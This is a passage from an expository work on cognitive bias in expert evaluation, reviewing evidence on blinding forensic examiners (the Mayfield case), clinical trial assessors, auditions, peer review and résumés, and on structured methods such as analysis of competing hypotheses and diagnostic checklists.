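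Someone other than the evaluator has to decide what the evaluator should not see, which is easy only when the information is irrelevant. A fingerprint examiner never needs to know whether the suspect has confessed, so a laboratory can hide this permanently. But she does need to see the suspect's fingerprint, which can also bias her, so the laboratory can only delay showing it to her. The FBI's best-known fingerprint error came mainly from information that was needed for the comparison but also biased the examiners.

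### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them abroad through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what the FBI did next.

On one of the prints, an FBI examiner marked seven places where a ridge ends or splits in two. A computer searched the FBI's files for similar prints and returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March, after a detailed comparison, the examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print on the bag. A second examiner, who knew this conclusion, confirmed it, and a unit chief agreed.

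The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing linking him to the attacks. On 13 April, the FBI heard that the Spanish police had compared the prints themselves and got a negative result. Two days later, before finding out why, the laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". It sent an examiner to Madrid on 21 April to explain the match, and the Spanish police agreed to look again. In early May, reporters began asking about an American suspect, and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, a person whose testimony a court needs.

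On 19 May, a court-appointed expert agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and on 24 May, after examining Daoud's prints, the FBI withdrew its identification.

The Inspector General could now compare the examiner's work with Daoud's finger, which had left the print on the bag. Daoud's and Mayfield's prints were unusually alike, with as many as ten features in roughly the same positions. A search through the prints of more than 47 million people is likely to turn up such near-matches. But the examiner had counted 15 matching features, and the other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that after seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner began to find its details in blurred parts of the print from the bag,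 an error known as circular reasoning.

The seven features marked for the computer search are the best evidence of this, because the examiner chose them before he saw Mayfield's print. He later changed five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, although four of those five had been right the first time. He told investigators that he normally disregarded his original markings when he compared prints, and no FBI rule prohibited this.

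The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, so it did not cause the error. But they had learned of it by the time the Spanish police objected, and one of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The laboratory could have withheld the details of Mayfield's life from its examiners altogether. They needed his fingerprint for the comparison, but the laboratory could have made them finish studying the print from the bag before they saw his. Even that might not have prevented the error, since the ten real similarities between the prints would have remained.

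The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that knowing the first conclusion had biased the second examiner, partly because the court's expert, who had no colleague to please, made the same mistake. This argument is weak because the expert also knew the FBI's conclusion. In a later talk, he described when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Everyone who checked the match before the Spanish police did knew that an examiner had already declared it.

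### Experiments on forensic examiners

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. They found a pair of prints for each expert that he or she had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague gave the expert this pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints. The experts had agreed months before to an unannounced test, but did not know that this was it. Only one repeated the original decision. Three now said that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide.

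The experiment had no control group, and experts sometimes change their minds without any prompting. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 72 examiners judged some of the same prints twice, several months apart, under conditions designed to minimise bias. They repeated about nine in ten of their identifications. If each of Dror's experts had a one-in-ten chance of changing a decision, at least four of the five would do so in only about one in 2,000 such experiments, so ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the reversals. But with only five experts, the true rate of reversals could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The suggestion was also extreme, and an expert who is told that a pair of prints is a world-famous mistake has good reason to believe it.

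Dror and Charlton used more ordinary suggestions in a second experiment, also published in 2006. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They received no background information for four pairs, and for the other four they received information that contradicted their earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

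| Earlier decision | Background information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | None | 1 of 12 |
| Same person | Suggested different people | 4 of 12 |
| Different people | None | 1 of 12 |
| Different people | Suggested the same person | 0 of 12 |

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that examiners in this experiment changed 17 per cent of their judgements after receiving such information. That is 4 of 24, but they also changed 2 of 24 (8 per cent) without it, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. One expert made three of the six changes. A confession did not lead any expert to declare a false match, the error that could convict an innocent person.

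The same article mentions a 2011 study of DNA evidence by Dror and Greg Hampikian. In a real rape case, one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against others. Two analysts who knew this had concluded that the DNA of one of the accused men could be in a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four found the evidence inconclusive, and 12 ruled the man out. The difference is striking, but the first two analysts worked in another laboratory and may have differed from the 17 in ways other than what they knew about the case.

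In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reviewed research on cognitive bias in forensic science for the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. They found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Among studies of practitioners or trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in nine of the 11 that tested it. The way examiners used the suspect's sample influenced conclusions in all four studies that tested it, and knowledge of an earlier decision did so in another four out of four.

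This agreement across disciplines is more convincing than any one of the small experiments. But a count of studies does not show how large the effects are, and journals may have been more willing to publish studies that found an effect. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions*, also warn that flawed methods and unrealistic tasks limit how far the findings apply to real casework. The research supports the claim that irrelevant information *can* change an expert's conclusion, especially when the evidence is unclear, but courts can't use it to determine how often this happens.

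### Linear sequential unmasking

Linear sequential unmasking controls both what forensic examiners see and when they see it. In a burglary case with a smudged fingerprint on a window frame, it could work as follows:

1. A case manager removes whatever the examiner does not need, such as a confession or the suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner sees only the print from the window. She marks nine features, rates six as clear and three as doubtful, and decides whether the print is good enough to use.
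3. She signs and dates this record, and can no longer alter it.
4. She receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
5. If the comparison makes her see a feature differently, she notes the change and her reason beside the original entry.
6. A second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion.

The first step matters because, according to Dror, fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time. The fifth is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who marked a clear split in a ridge can't quietly change it to an ending because the suspect's ridge ends there. In 2015, Dror and several colleagues suggested a stricter version, in which examiners may revise only the features they rated as doubtful. In the Mayfield case, such a record would have shown that the examiner had changed five of his seven original features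 to fit the suspect's print, and a reviewer could have asked him why.

The FBI has adopted part of this. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports that examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. The sixth step, blind verification, applies only to the riskiest cases, such as those with a single print. In other cases, the second examiner still receives the first examiner's notes and knows the conclusion.

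The FBI's research suggests that it should use blind verification more widely. In a study of examiners' accuracy, other participants, judging independently, caught every false identification and most of the false exclusions. The FBI also told the Inspector General that it had not issued a report with a known fingerprint error since 2004. That record is only mildly reassuring, because the FBI did not discover the Mayfield error until a foreign police force found the right man.

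Support for the procedure has grown faster than the evidence that it reduces errors. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) recommends an expanded version for psychiatrists and psychologists who evaluate people for courts, but does not test it. Most experiments show that information can bias examiners. It is reasonable to infer that delaying it would help, but a stronger test would randomly assign real cases or planted samples in a working laboratory to the old procedure or the new one and count the errors.

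Under the expanded version, experts should also put the evidence they do need in order, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Otgaar and colleagues thought that the recording of the child's police interview should come first, then its transcript, then the suspect's statement. About 31 per cent chose this order, but half put the transcript before the recording. Some feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. The rule can't settle the order if experts disagree about which item is most biasing. Fingerprints are a simpler case, because the print from the scene is the evidence and the suspect's print is only there for comparison.

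### When the hidden information is useful

Critics of blinding object that context can make examiners more accurate. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In the study, 195 members of the public watched short clips, similar to security footage, of people walking down a corridor. They then saw a face and judged whether it belonged to the person in the clip. Before some of these judgements, they read that someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces had already declared a match. When the face did match, reading this made participants more accurate, faster and more confident. Police usually have some reason to suspect the person they have arrested, so an examiner who defers to their suspicion may also be right more often.

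But a court combines the examiner's report with other evidence. If, for example, the rest of the evidence puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 10, a confession multiplies them by 5, and the fingerprint evidence alone multiplies them by 4, the court should arrive at odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. But if the examiner knows about the confession and becomes more confident in the match because of it, her report might seem to multiply the odds by 20. The court would then count the confession twice and arrive at odds of 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. Knowing about the confession may make the examiner right more often, but it would make the court too sure of its verdict.

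*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a related argument by William Thompson, who modelled how examiners' decisions affect verdicts. In his model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, though the size of the increase depends on the model's assumptions. Counting evidence twice is a more general problem, which also arises when the members of a hiring panel all read the same enthusiastic reference before giving supposedly independent scores.

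Some information is necessary. A pathologist, for example, may be unable to establish why somebody died without knowing the person's medical history. Otgaar and colleagues recommend that she examine the body first and read the history afterwards. The only drawback is that the history cannot guide her first examination, which matters if it would have told her where to look. She can examine the body again after reading it, as long as she records any changes to her findings.

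### Assessors in clinical trials

Medical researchers have much more evidence on blinding than forensic scientists do. In a clinical trial, an assessor who knows which patients received the treatment may see the improvement she expects. John Noseworthy and colleagues reported a clear example in 1994 from a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. Neurologists who knew what each patient had received found that one treatment helped, but others who examined the same patients without knowing this found no benefit.

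In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same either-or outcome, such as "improved" or "not improved". On average, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without treatment, was 36 per cent more favourable to the treatment when assessors were not blinded (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 57 per cent). A bias of this size could make a useless treatment seem to cut bad outcomes from 50 to 39 per cent. A 2013 review of 16 trials that used rating scales found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations.

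In 2020, Helene Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues published a much larger study, MetaBLIND, which found no clear effect of blinding. It compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. For blinding of assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.86 to 1.18, which excludes the earlier average of 0.64.

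The earlier reviews have the better design, because blinded and unblinded assessors saw the same patients. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may also have differed in their patients, doses or general quality, and these differences could have hidden an effect of blinding. But researchers who use two sets of assessors may do so because they expect bias, so the trials in the 2012 review could be unusually prone to it. An exaggeration of between 4 and 14 per cent would fit the intervals of both studies. MetaBLIND still recommends blinding as a safeguard. This is sensible where blinding is cheap, but the evidence does not justify assuming that every unblinded trial has exaggerated its results by a third.

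### Auditions behind a screen

The most famous example of blinding in hiring comes from American orchestras, many of which began putting a screen between the musician and the jury in the 1970s and 1980s. Some also laid carpet to hide the sound of heels. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied audition records for about 7,000 musicians from eight major orchestras. They reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 per cent, and credited it with perhaps a quarter of the increase in the proportion of women in orchestras.

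The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. In 2019, the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out that, on simple averages, women did worse relative to men in screened auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse had noticed this and thought screens had encouraged less accomplished women to apply. They therefore concentrated on musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The women in this group mostly did better behind the screen, but did worse in semi-final rounds. The statistician Andrew Gelman added that the estimates were very uncertain and he could not find clear support for the headline figure of 50 per cent.

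Goldin and Rouse were right to compare the same musicians, because a change in who applies can easily hide the effect of a screen. However, few musicians had auditioned both ways, and orchestras did not adopt screens at random. An orchestra that wanted to hire more women may have introduced a screen and made other changes too. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged large margins of error and the contrary result in the semi-finals. The *Princeton Alumni Weekly* article on Pronin mentions only that screens significantly increased the number of women. Screens may well have helped, but we cannot tell from this study by how much.

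### Anonymous peer review

Peer review has been studied in a much cleaner experiment. In *Nobel and novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. To prevent the names from affecting who agreed to take part, the team sent some invitations without a name and randomly assigned those who accepted to one of the three versions.

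| Author shown to the reviewer | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Little-known researcher | 65% |

Since everyone read the same paper, the author's name caused the difference in their judgments. The experiment can't show which group judged the paper correctly, and it used only one paper and an extreme contrast in reputation. A laureate's name could also be evidence that the work is careful, but an editor can take reputation into account after reading the reviews. If the referees have already done so, she can't tell how much of their praise is for the paper.

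A second experiment covered far more papers. For a computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues assigned each of about 500 submissions to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and authors from leading universities and companies.

Referees can sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous paper from its topic, its references or a version posted online. Claire Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess, and reported in 2018 that between 74 and 90 per cent of reviews contained no correct guess. Imperfect blinding can still remove most of a bias. If a quarter of the reviewers in Huber's experiment had recognised the laureate's work from an anonymous copy, and none had recognised the novice's, about 42 per cent would have recommended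 rejecting the paper if it was the laureate's and 48 per cent if it was the novice's. The gap would have been 6 points instead of 42. Well-known authors would keep this remaining advantage because reviewers can recognise their work more easily.

### Anonymous job applications

The worst result for blinding comes from France. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) studied a trial by the public employment service. The trial randomly assigned participating firms, all volunteers, to receive either ordinary applications or ones without names and other identifying details. It counted people from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates.

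| Candidates | Chance of an interview, ordinary application | Chance of an interview, anonymous application |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 22 |
| Majority | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 6 |

Anonymity was supposed to narrow the gap but made it much wider. The researchers offer two explanations. Firms that volunteered already tended to treat minority candidates comparatively well, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to remove. Recruiters may also have made allowances for a candidate's background. For example, they might overlook a period of unemployment if they knew the candidate came from a poor suburb. An anonymous application still showed the unemployment but hid the background that helped explain it.

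An Australian experiment suggests that recruiters sometimes deliberately favour the candidates whom anonymity is supposed to protect. In 2017, the government's behavioural economics team asked more than 2,100 public servants to shortlist candidates from invented applications. Those who could see the candidates' names were 2.9 per cent more likely to shortlist women, and 3.2 per cent less likely to shortlist men, than those who could not. The effects were small, and the participants may have guessed the purpose of the exercise.

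Anonymous applications had a better result in Gothenburg, where some city districts tried them between 2004 and 2006. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found in 2012 that anonymity improved the chances of an interview for both women and people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because interviewers could see who they were. The districts did not adopt the procedure at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the French trial. However, the French trial included only firms that volunteered. Anonymity would probably help more at firms that discriminate, which have the least reason to volunteer.

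Before removing names from applications, an employer should find out whether its recruiters discriminate against some candidates or make allowances for them. It could send the same applications to two groups of recruiters, with names for one group and without names for the other, and compare the shortlists. Removing names will help candidates who are overlooked because of discrimination, but it will also stop recruiters from making allowances, even if the employer approves of them.

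An employer that wants to help disadvantaged candidates can still use blinding if it reveals their circumstances only after recruiters have scored anonymous work samples. It then makes whatever allowance its policy and the law permit. The allowance becomes a written decision that others can examine and dispute, and no longer depends on how sympathetic a particular recruiter feels. A fixed allowance is cruder than the judgment of a recruiter who understands why someone was out of work for a year, but the employer could ask candidates to explain any gap and pass on the explanation without their names.

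## Whether structured methods of weighing evidence help

Blinding controls what evaluators see, but they still have to decide what conclusion the evidence supports. An intelligence analyst may have forty reports that point in different directions, and nobody can remove the misleading ones without first doing the analysis. For such work, institutions have turned to structured methods, which prescribe the steps of the reasoning. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst scores each piece of evidence against each hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. After the attacks of September 2001 and the false reports of Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and ACH became a standard part of analysts'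 training.

### How ACH works

Heuer thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, because most evidence fits several explanations. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but not what is wrong. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to break this habit by making analysts compare each piece of evidence with all the hypotheses before moving on to the next piece.

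Suppose that a country has massed troops on its neighbour's border. The analysts would go through eight steps:

1. A group with varied views lists the possible explanations, here an exercise, a bluff to win concessions, or an invasion. They keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support, since a well-planned deception would leave little evidence.
2. They list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but have not seen.
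3. They rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from +2 (very consistent) to −2 (very inconsistent).
4. They reconsider the hypotheses and set aside items that fit all of them equally well.
5. They add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one closest to zero is provisionally the most likely.
6. They check how the ranking would change if a crucial item were wrong.
7. They report how likely each hypothesis is, and not just the winner.
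8. They list future events that would show they were mistaken.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops are on the border | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| The government has demanded changes to a border treaty | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| The army has sent fresh blood to field hospitals | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| The army has not called up its reserves | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −3 | −1 | −2 |

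The troops drop out at the fourth step because they fit every explanation. Among the remaining items, the positive ratings for an invasion add up to more than those for a bluff, but the method ignores positive ratings, so the bluff ranks first. The sixth step shows that this result is fragile. If the army could invade without its reserves, invasion would lose its −2 and move into first place, so the analysts most need to find out whether it could.

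### Why counting contrary evidence can mislead

Heuer ignored supporting evidence because he thought any amount of it could fit a false hypothesis, while one contrary fact may be enough to reject it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, suspect that this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hypotheses in intelligence usually concern particular events, and few facts could rule one out completely. For example, an army may still invade even if it has not called up its reserves.

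When evidence only makes a hypothesis less likely, the analyst has to consider how likely it was to begin with. Suppose that past experience gives an exercise a 90 per cent chance and an invasion 10 per cent, leaving bluffs aside. A report then arrives that analysts would expect to see in 40 per cent of exercises and 60 per cent of invasions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an exercise is now:

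(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 86 per cent

The report has barely changed the probabilities. But an analyst could reasonably mark it as inconsistent with an exercise and consistent with an invasion, and the count would then rank invasion first. It would take six independent reports of this strength to make an invasion more likely than an exercise. After five, the probability of an exercise would still be 54 per cent. ACH lets analysts list past experience as evidence, but no step requires them to, and a single row in the matrix could not give it enough weight.

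Ignoring support causes a different error. Mandel and colleagues imagine five pieces of evidence, of which four fit hypothesis A very well and one strongly contradicts it. The same evidence is nearly neutral about hypothesis B, except for one item that mildly contradicts it. B wins with a score of −1 against A's −2, although four of the five items favour A. A careful analyst could avoid this by marking an item as inconsistent with B whenever it is less likely under B than under A. The instructions don't include this rule, because they never define "consistent".

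Because of this vagueness, people who agree about the evidence can also reach opposite conclusions. Suppose three analysts think that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more heavily against B. All of them score A at −5. The first uses −2 readily, scores B at −6, and ranks A first. The second reserves −2 for extreme cases, scores B at only −3, and ranks B first. The third gives −2 to two of the three items against B and −1 to the other, so A and B tie.

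### Tests of ACH

ACH had been in use for years before anyone ran a controlled test of whether it reduced confirmation bias. For *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004; published in a journal as Lehner and colleagues, 2008), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Half of the participants used ACH. The evidence came in four batches, and after each batch the participants divided 100 points among three possible causes. The researchers then checked whether people who favoured a cause rated the next batch as more supportive of it.

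They did, with an average correlation of .28 in the group using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and .36 in the other group, a difference too small to rule out chance. People hardly ever mistook contrary evidence for support, but they gave it less weight. Among participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was .19 with ACH and .77 without it. Among those who had, it was .30 with ACH and .18 without. ACH seemed to help only the participants without analyst experience, but that comparison involved only seven people in one group and five in the other. The two groups also rated the evidence at different times, one while reading it and the other at the end.

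A larger experiment tested 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day course in ACH before the test and the other half to take it afterwards. All of them read about a captured man from a region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. They also learned 12 facts about him, such as his age and languages, and how common each was in every tribe. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent that he belongs to each of the four tribes, respectively. The article by Mandel and colleagues and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) both report the results.

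| | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error for each tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between a fact's rated and actual usefulness | .68 | .17 |

ACH did not make the analysts more accurate. Mandel and colleagues argue that it can even do harm, but the five-point difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size (p = .14). The evidence that ACH draws attention away from base rates is much stronger. The last row shows a real benefit, since the trained analysts were far better at recognising which facts mattered. But they had no sound way to combine those facts, and the trained analysts who recognised them best were no more accurate than the others.

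Two statistical corrections, which anyone could apply after the analysts had answered, did improve accuracy. The first adjusts each analyst's four probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. If an analyst answers 20, 30, 40 and 30, a total of 120, the correction takes 5 points off each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35 per cent. The second averages the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 per cent.

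These gains are less impressive than they sound. The same correction cut the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21, so much of the benefit comes from arithmetic rather than the analysts' knowledge. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst after correction. Copying the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error of 9.5 points, about the same as the combined answer of 50 professionals, but would have picked the wrong tribe. The corrections take little effort and are worth making, but they don't replace a method for using the evidence.

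Later tests also found no clear benefit from ACH. In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version that the British government taught its analysts, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. She found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the effects of the order in which people read the evidence. With her sample, she had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so this result alone is weak evidence against ACH. In 2020, Enide Maegherman and colleagues reported a test on 191 law students who investigated a suspect. Those trained in ACH looked for evidence of innocence no more than the others did, but both groups already preferred evidence of innocence to evidence of guilt, and only about a third of the trained students used the matrix.

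One objection to the experiment with the tribes is that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore had 227 Canadian graduates judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was a background check, with a verdict such as "likely", and two informants of varying reliability. ACH users were no better than the others at giving probabilities that added up to 100 per cent or were consistent with their own views of the sources. The six cases included mirror-image pairs, which should have received mirror-image answers. ACH users missed this by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

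Karvetski and Mandel also found that worthless evidence affected the ACH scores. A claim from an informant whom participants thought as likely to be wrong as right should not have favoured either hypothesis, but on average it moved the scores about a third as much as a claim they considered certain. The participants were amateurs with brief instructions. Because the cases had no correct answers, the experiment could test whether their reasoning was consistent but not whether it was accurate.

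In two experiments published in 2024, Dhami and other colleagues examined the assumptions behind ACH. In one, 161 students and university staff saw the same evidence in different layouts. Fewer relied only on supporting evidence when each hypothesis had its own row than when it had its own column, as in ACH. In the other, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets made choices between hypotheses that revealed their strategy. About 66 per cent balanced the evidence for and against, 19 per cent used only supporting evidence, and 15 per cent used only contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all who balanced the evidence responded correctly when its credibility changed, compared with a third of those who used only contrary evidence.

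This suggests that many analysts already do something better than ACH teaches. It does not show that they are free of confirmation bias, because the researchers had labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent before the analysts saw it. In the *Iowa* experiment, the bias arose when people decided for themselves how much an item counted.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Mandel helped run several of those experiments, but Whitesmith, Lehner and Maegherman worked separately and did not find a reliable benefit either. The review advises agencies to stop requiring ACH. This seems right, since a required method should have evidence in its favour, and ACH has very little after more than two decades.

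### What its defenders say

Supporters reply that ACH was never supposed to produce the answer. Heuer wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision", and called the count only a rough ranking. He saw much of the method's value in the written record, which lets a colleague see what the analyst considered, find where they disagree and argue about that. None of these experiments measured this advantage.

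A record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached her conclusion. Heuer advised analysts who disagree with their matrix to add whatever they have left out until it reflects their best judgement. This may reveal a hidden assumption, but it also lets an analyst adjust the ratings until they support what she already believed. By contrast, Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. A supervisor could at least have spotted the mismatch and asked about it, which would have been impossible if the analysts had written nothing down.

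Another reply is that the analysts did not use ACH properly. Only 5 of the 25 counted contrary evidence alone, and most added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested a course in ACH more than the method itself. But an agency that adopts a method gets the version its staff use, and even the version in the British Ministry of Defence's handbook differs from the original, because analysts add up scores for how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Following the instructions more closely would probably not have helped the analysts in this case, because they would have discarded more information.

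The best reply is that the experiments did not test the first step of ACH, listing hypotheses. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, so ACH could not help anyone think of one they had missed. Real analysts have to come up with their own, and they may never consider that an adversary is deceiving them. Mandel and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy task is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This is plausible for the scoring, but it doesn't apply to a step the task left out. Nobody has yet shown that ACH helps people list hypotheses, and a group can list possible explanations without filling in a matrix.

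### Considering the opposite

A much simpler technique, consider-the-opposite, has better support. People using it look for reasons why their first judgement could be wrong. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty graded research on whether it deters murder. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have given a study the same marks if its results had pointed the other way. The students asked to be unbiased still favoured the research on their own side, while those who imagined the opposite result graded the studies much more evenly.

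The second instruction probably worked better because it gave the students something definite to do. A referee who is told to be fair has to detect her bias and guess its size. If she instead asks herself what she would have thought of the same methods had they produced the opposite result, she can compare that judgement with her first one and use the difference as a rough measure of her bias. The measure depends on how well she can imagine her reaction, but it usually tells her more than introspection would.

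Asking people for reasons against a judgment also reduces some other biases. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. They reported in 2000 that asking for arguments against that price cut its influence by about two-thirds. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident when they wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason why it might be right made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of one.

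Heuer's question, whether the opposite would have been surprising, applies the same idea to hindsight bias, and some evidence supports this approach. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff told people the result of a scientific study and asked them to explain how it could have turned out differently. These people still showed hindsight bias, but less than others did, whereas a general warning had not reduced the bias.

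Asking people for more counter-arguments can increase hindsight bias. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker tested this with Fischhoff's passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Participants who knew the outcome were asked to list either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias. They had found the task difficult, and apparently concluded that if alternatives were so hard to think of, the actual outcome must have been likely.

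Schwarz and others had reported a similar effect in 1991. People who recalled twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, an example of the availability heuristic. Journals have since retracted several of Sanna's later papers because of doubts about the data, so an independent replication of the 2002 experiment would be valuable. Until then, it makes sense for a review form to ask for one or two serious objections instead of a long list. A committee that wants more can ask each member for two, so that nobody has to struggle to think of ten.

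### Checklists in medical diagnosis

Many diagnostic errors happen because a doctor settles on the first diagnosis that fits, and a checklist can remind her of others. The best summary of the evidence, a 2022 meta-analysis by Justine Staal and colleagues, covered 29 studies of checklists and similar aids with 2,732 participants. After excluding three studies in which people had practised with the aid beforehand, the researchers found a small improvement in accuracy (g = 0.20, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). The average doctor or student with such an aid would do better than about 58 per cent of those without one.

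Trials with real patients are rare. John Ely and Mark Graber randomly assigned 14 physicians to work as usual or to read a list of possible diagnoses aloud with each patient. The physicians with lists considered more diagnoses, 6.5 per patient compared with 3.4. Ely and Graber followed up 100 patients a month later and reported in 2015 that the error rate was 11 per cent with the list and 18 per cent without it. The trial recorded only 17 errors, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = .46). As with the analysts who learned ACH, a better process did not clearly lead to better answers, though a trial this small could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

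Whether a list of possible diagnoses helps depends largely on what is on it. In an experiment published in 2021, Juliane Kämmer and colleagues had 90 medical students diagnose patients on a computer. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in only half of their cases.

| What the students received | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No list | 49% |
| A list that included the correct diagnosis | 75% |
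| A list that did not include it | 43% |

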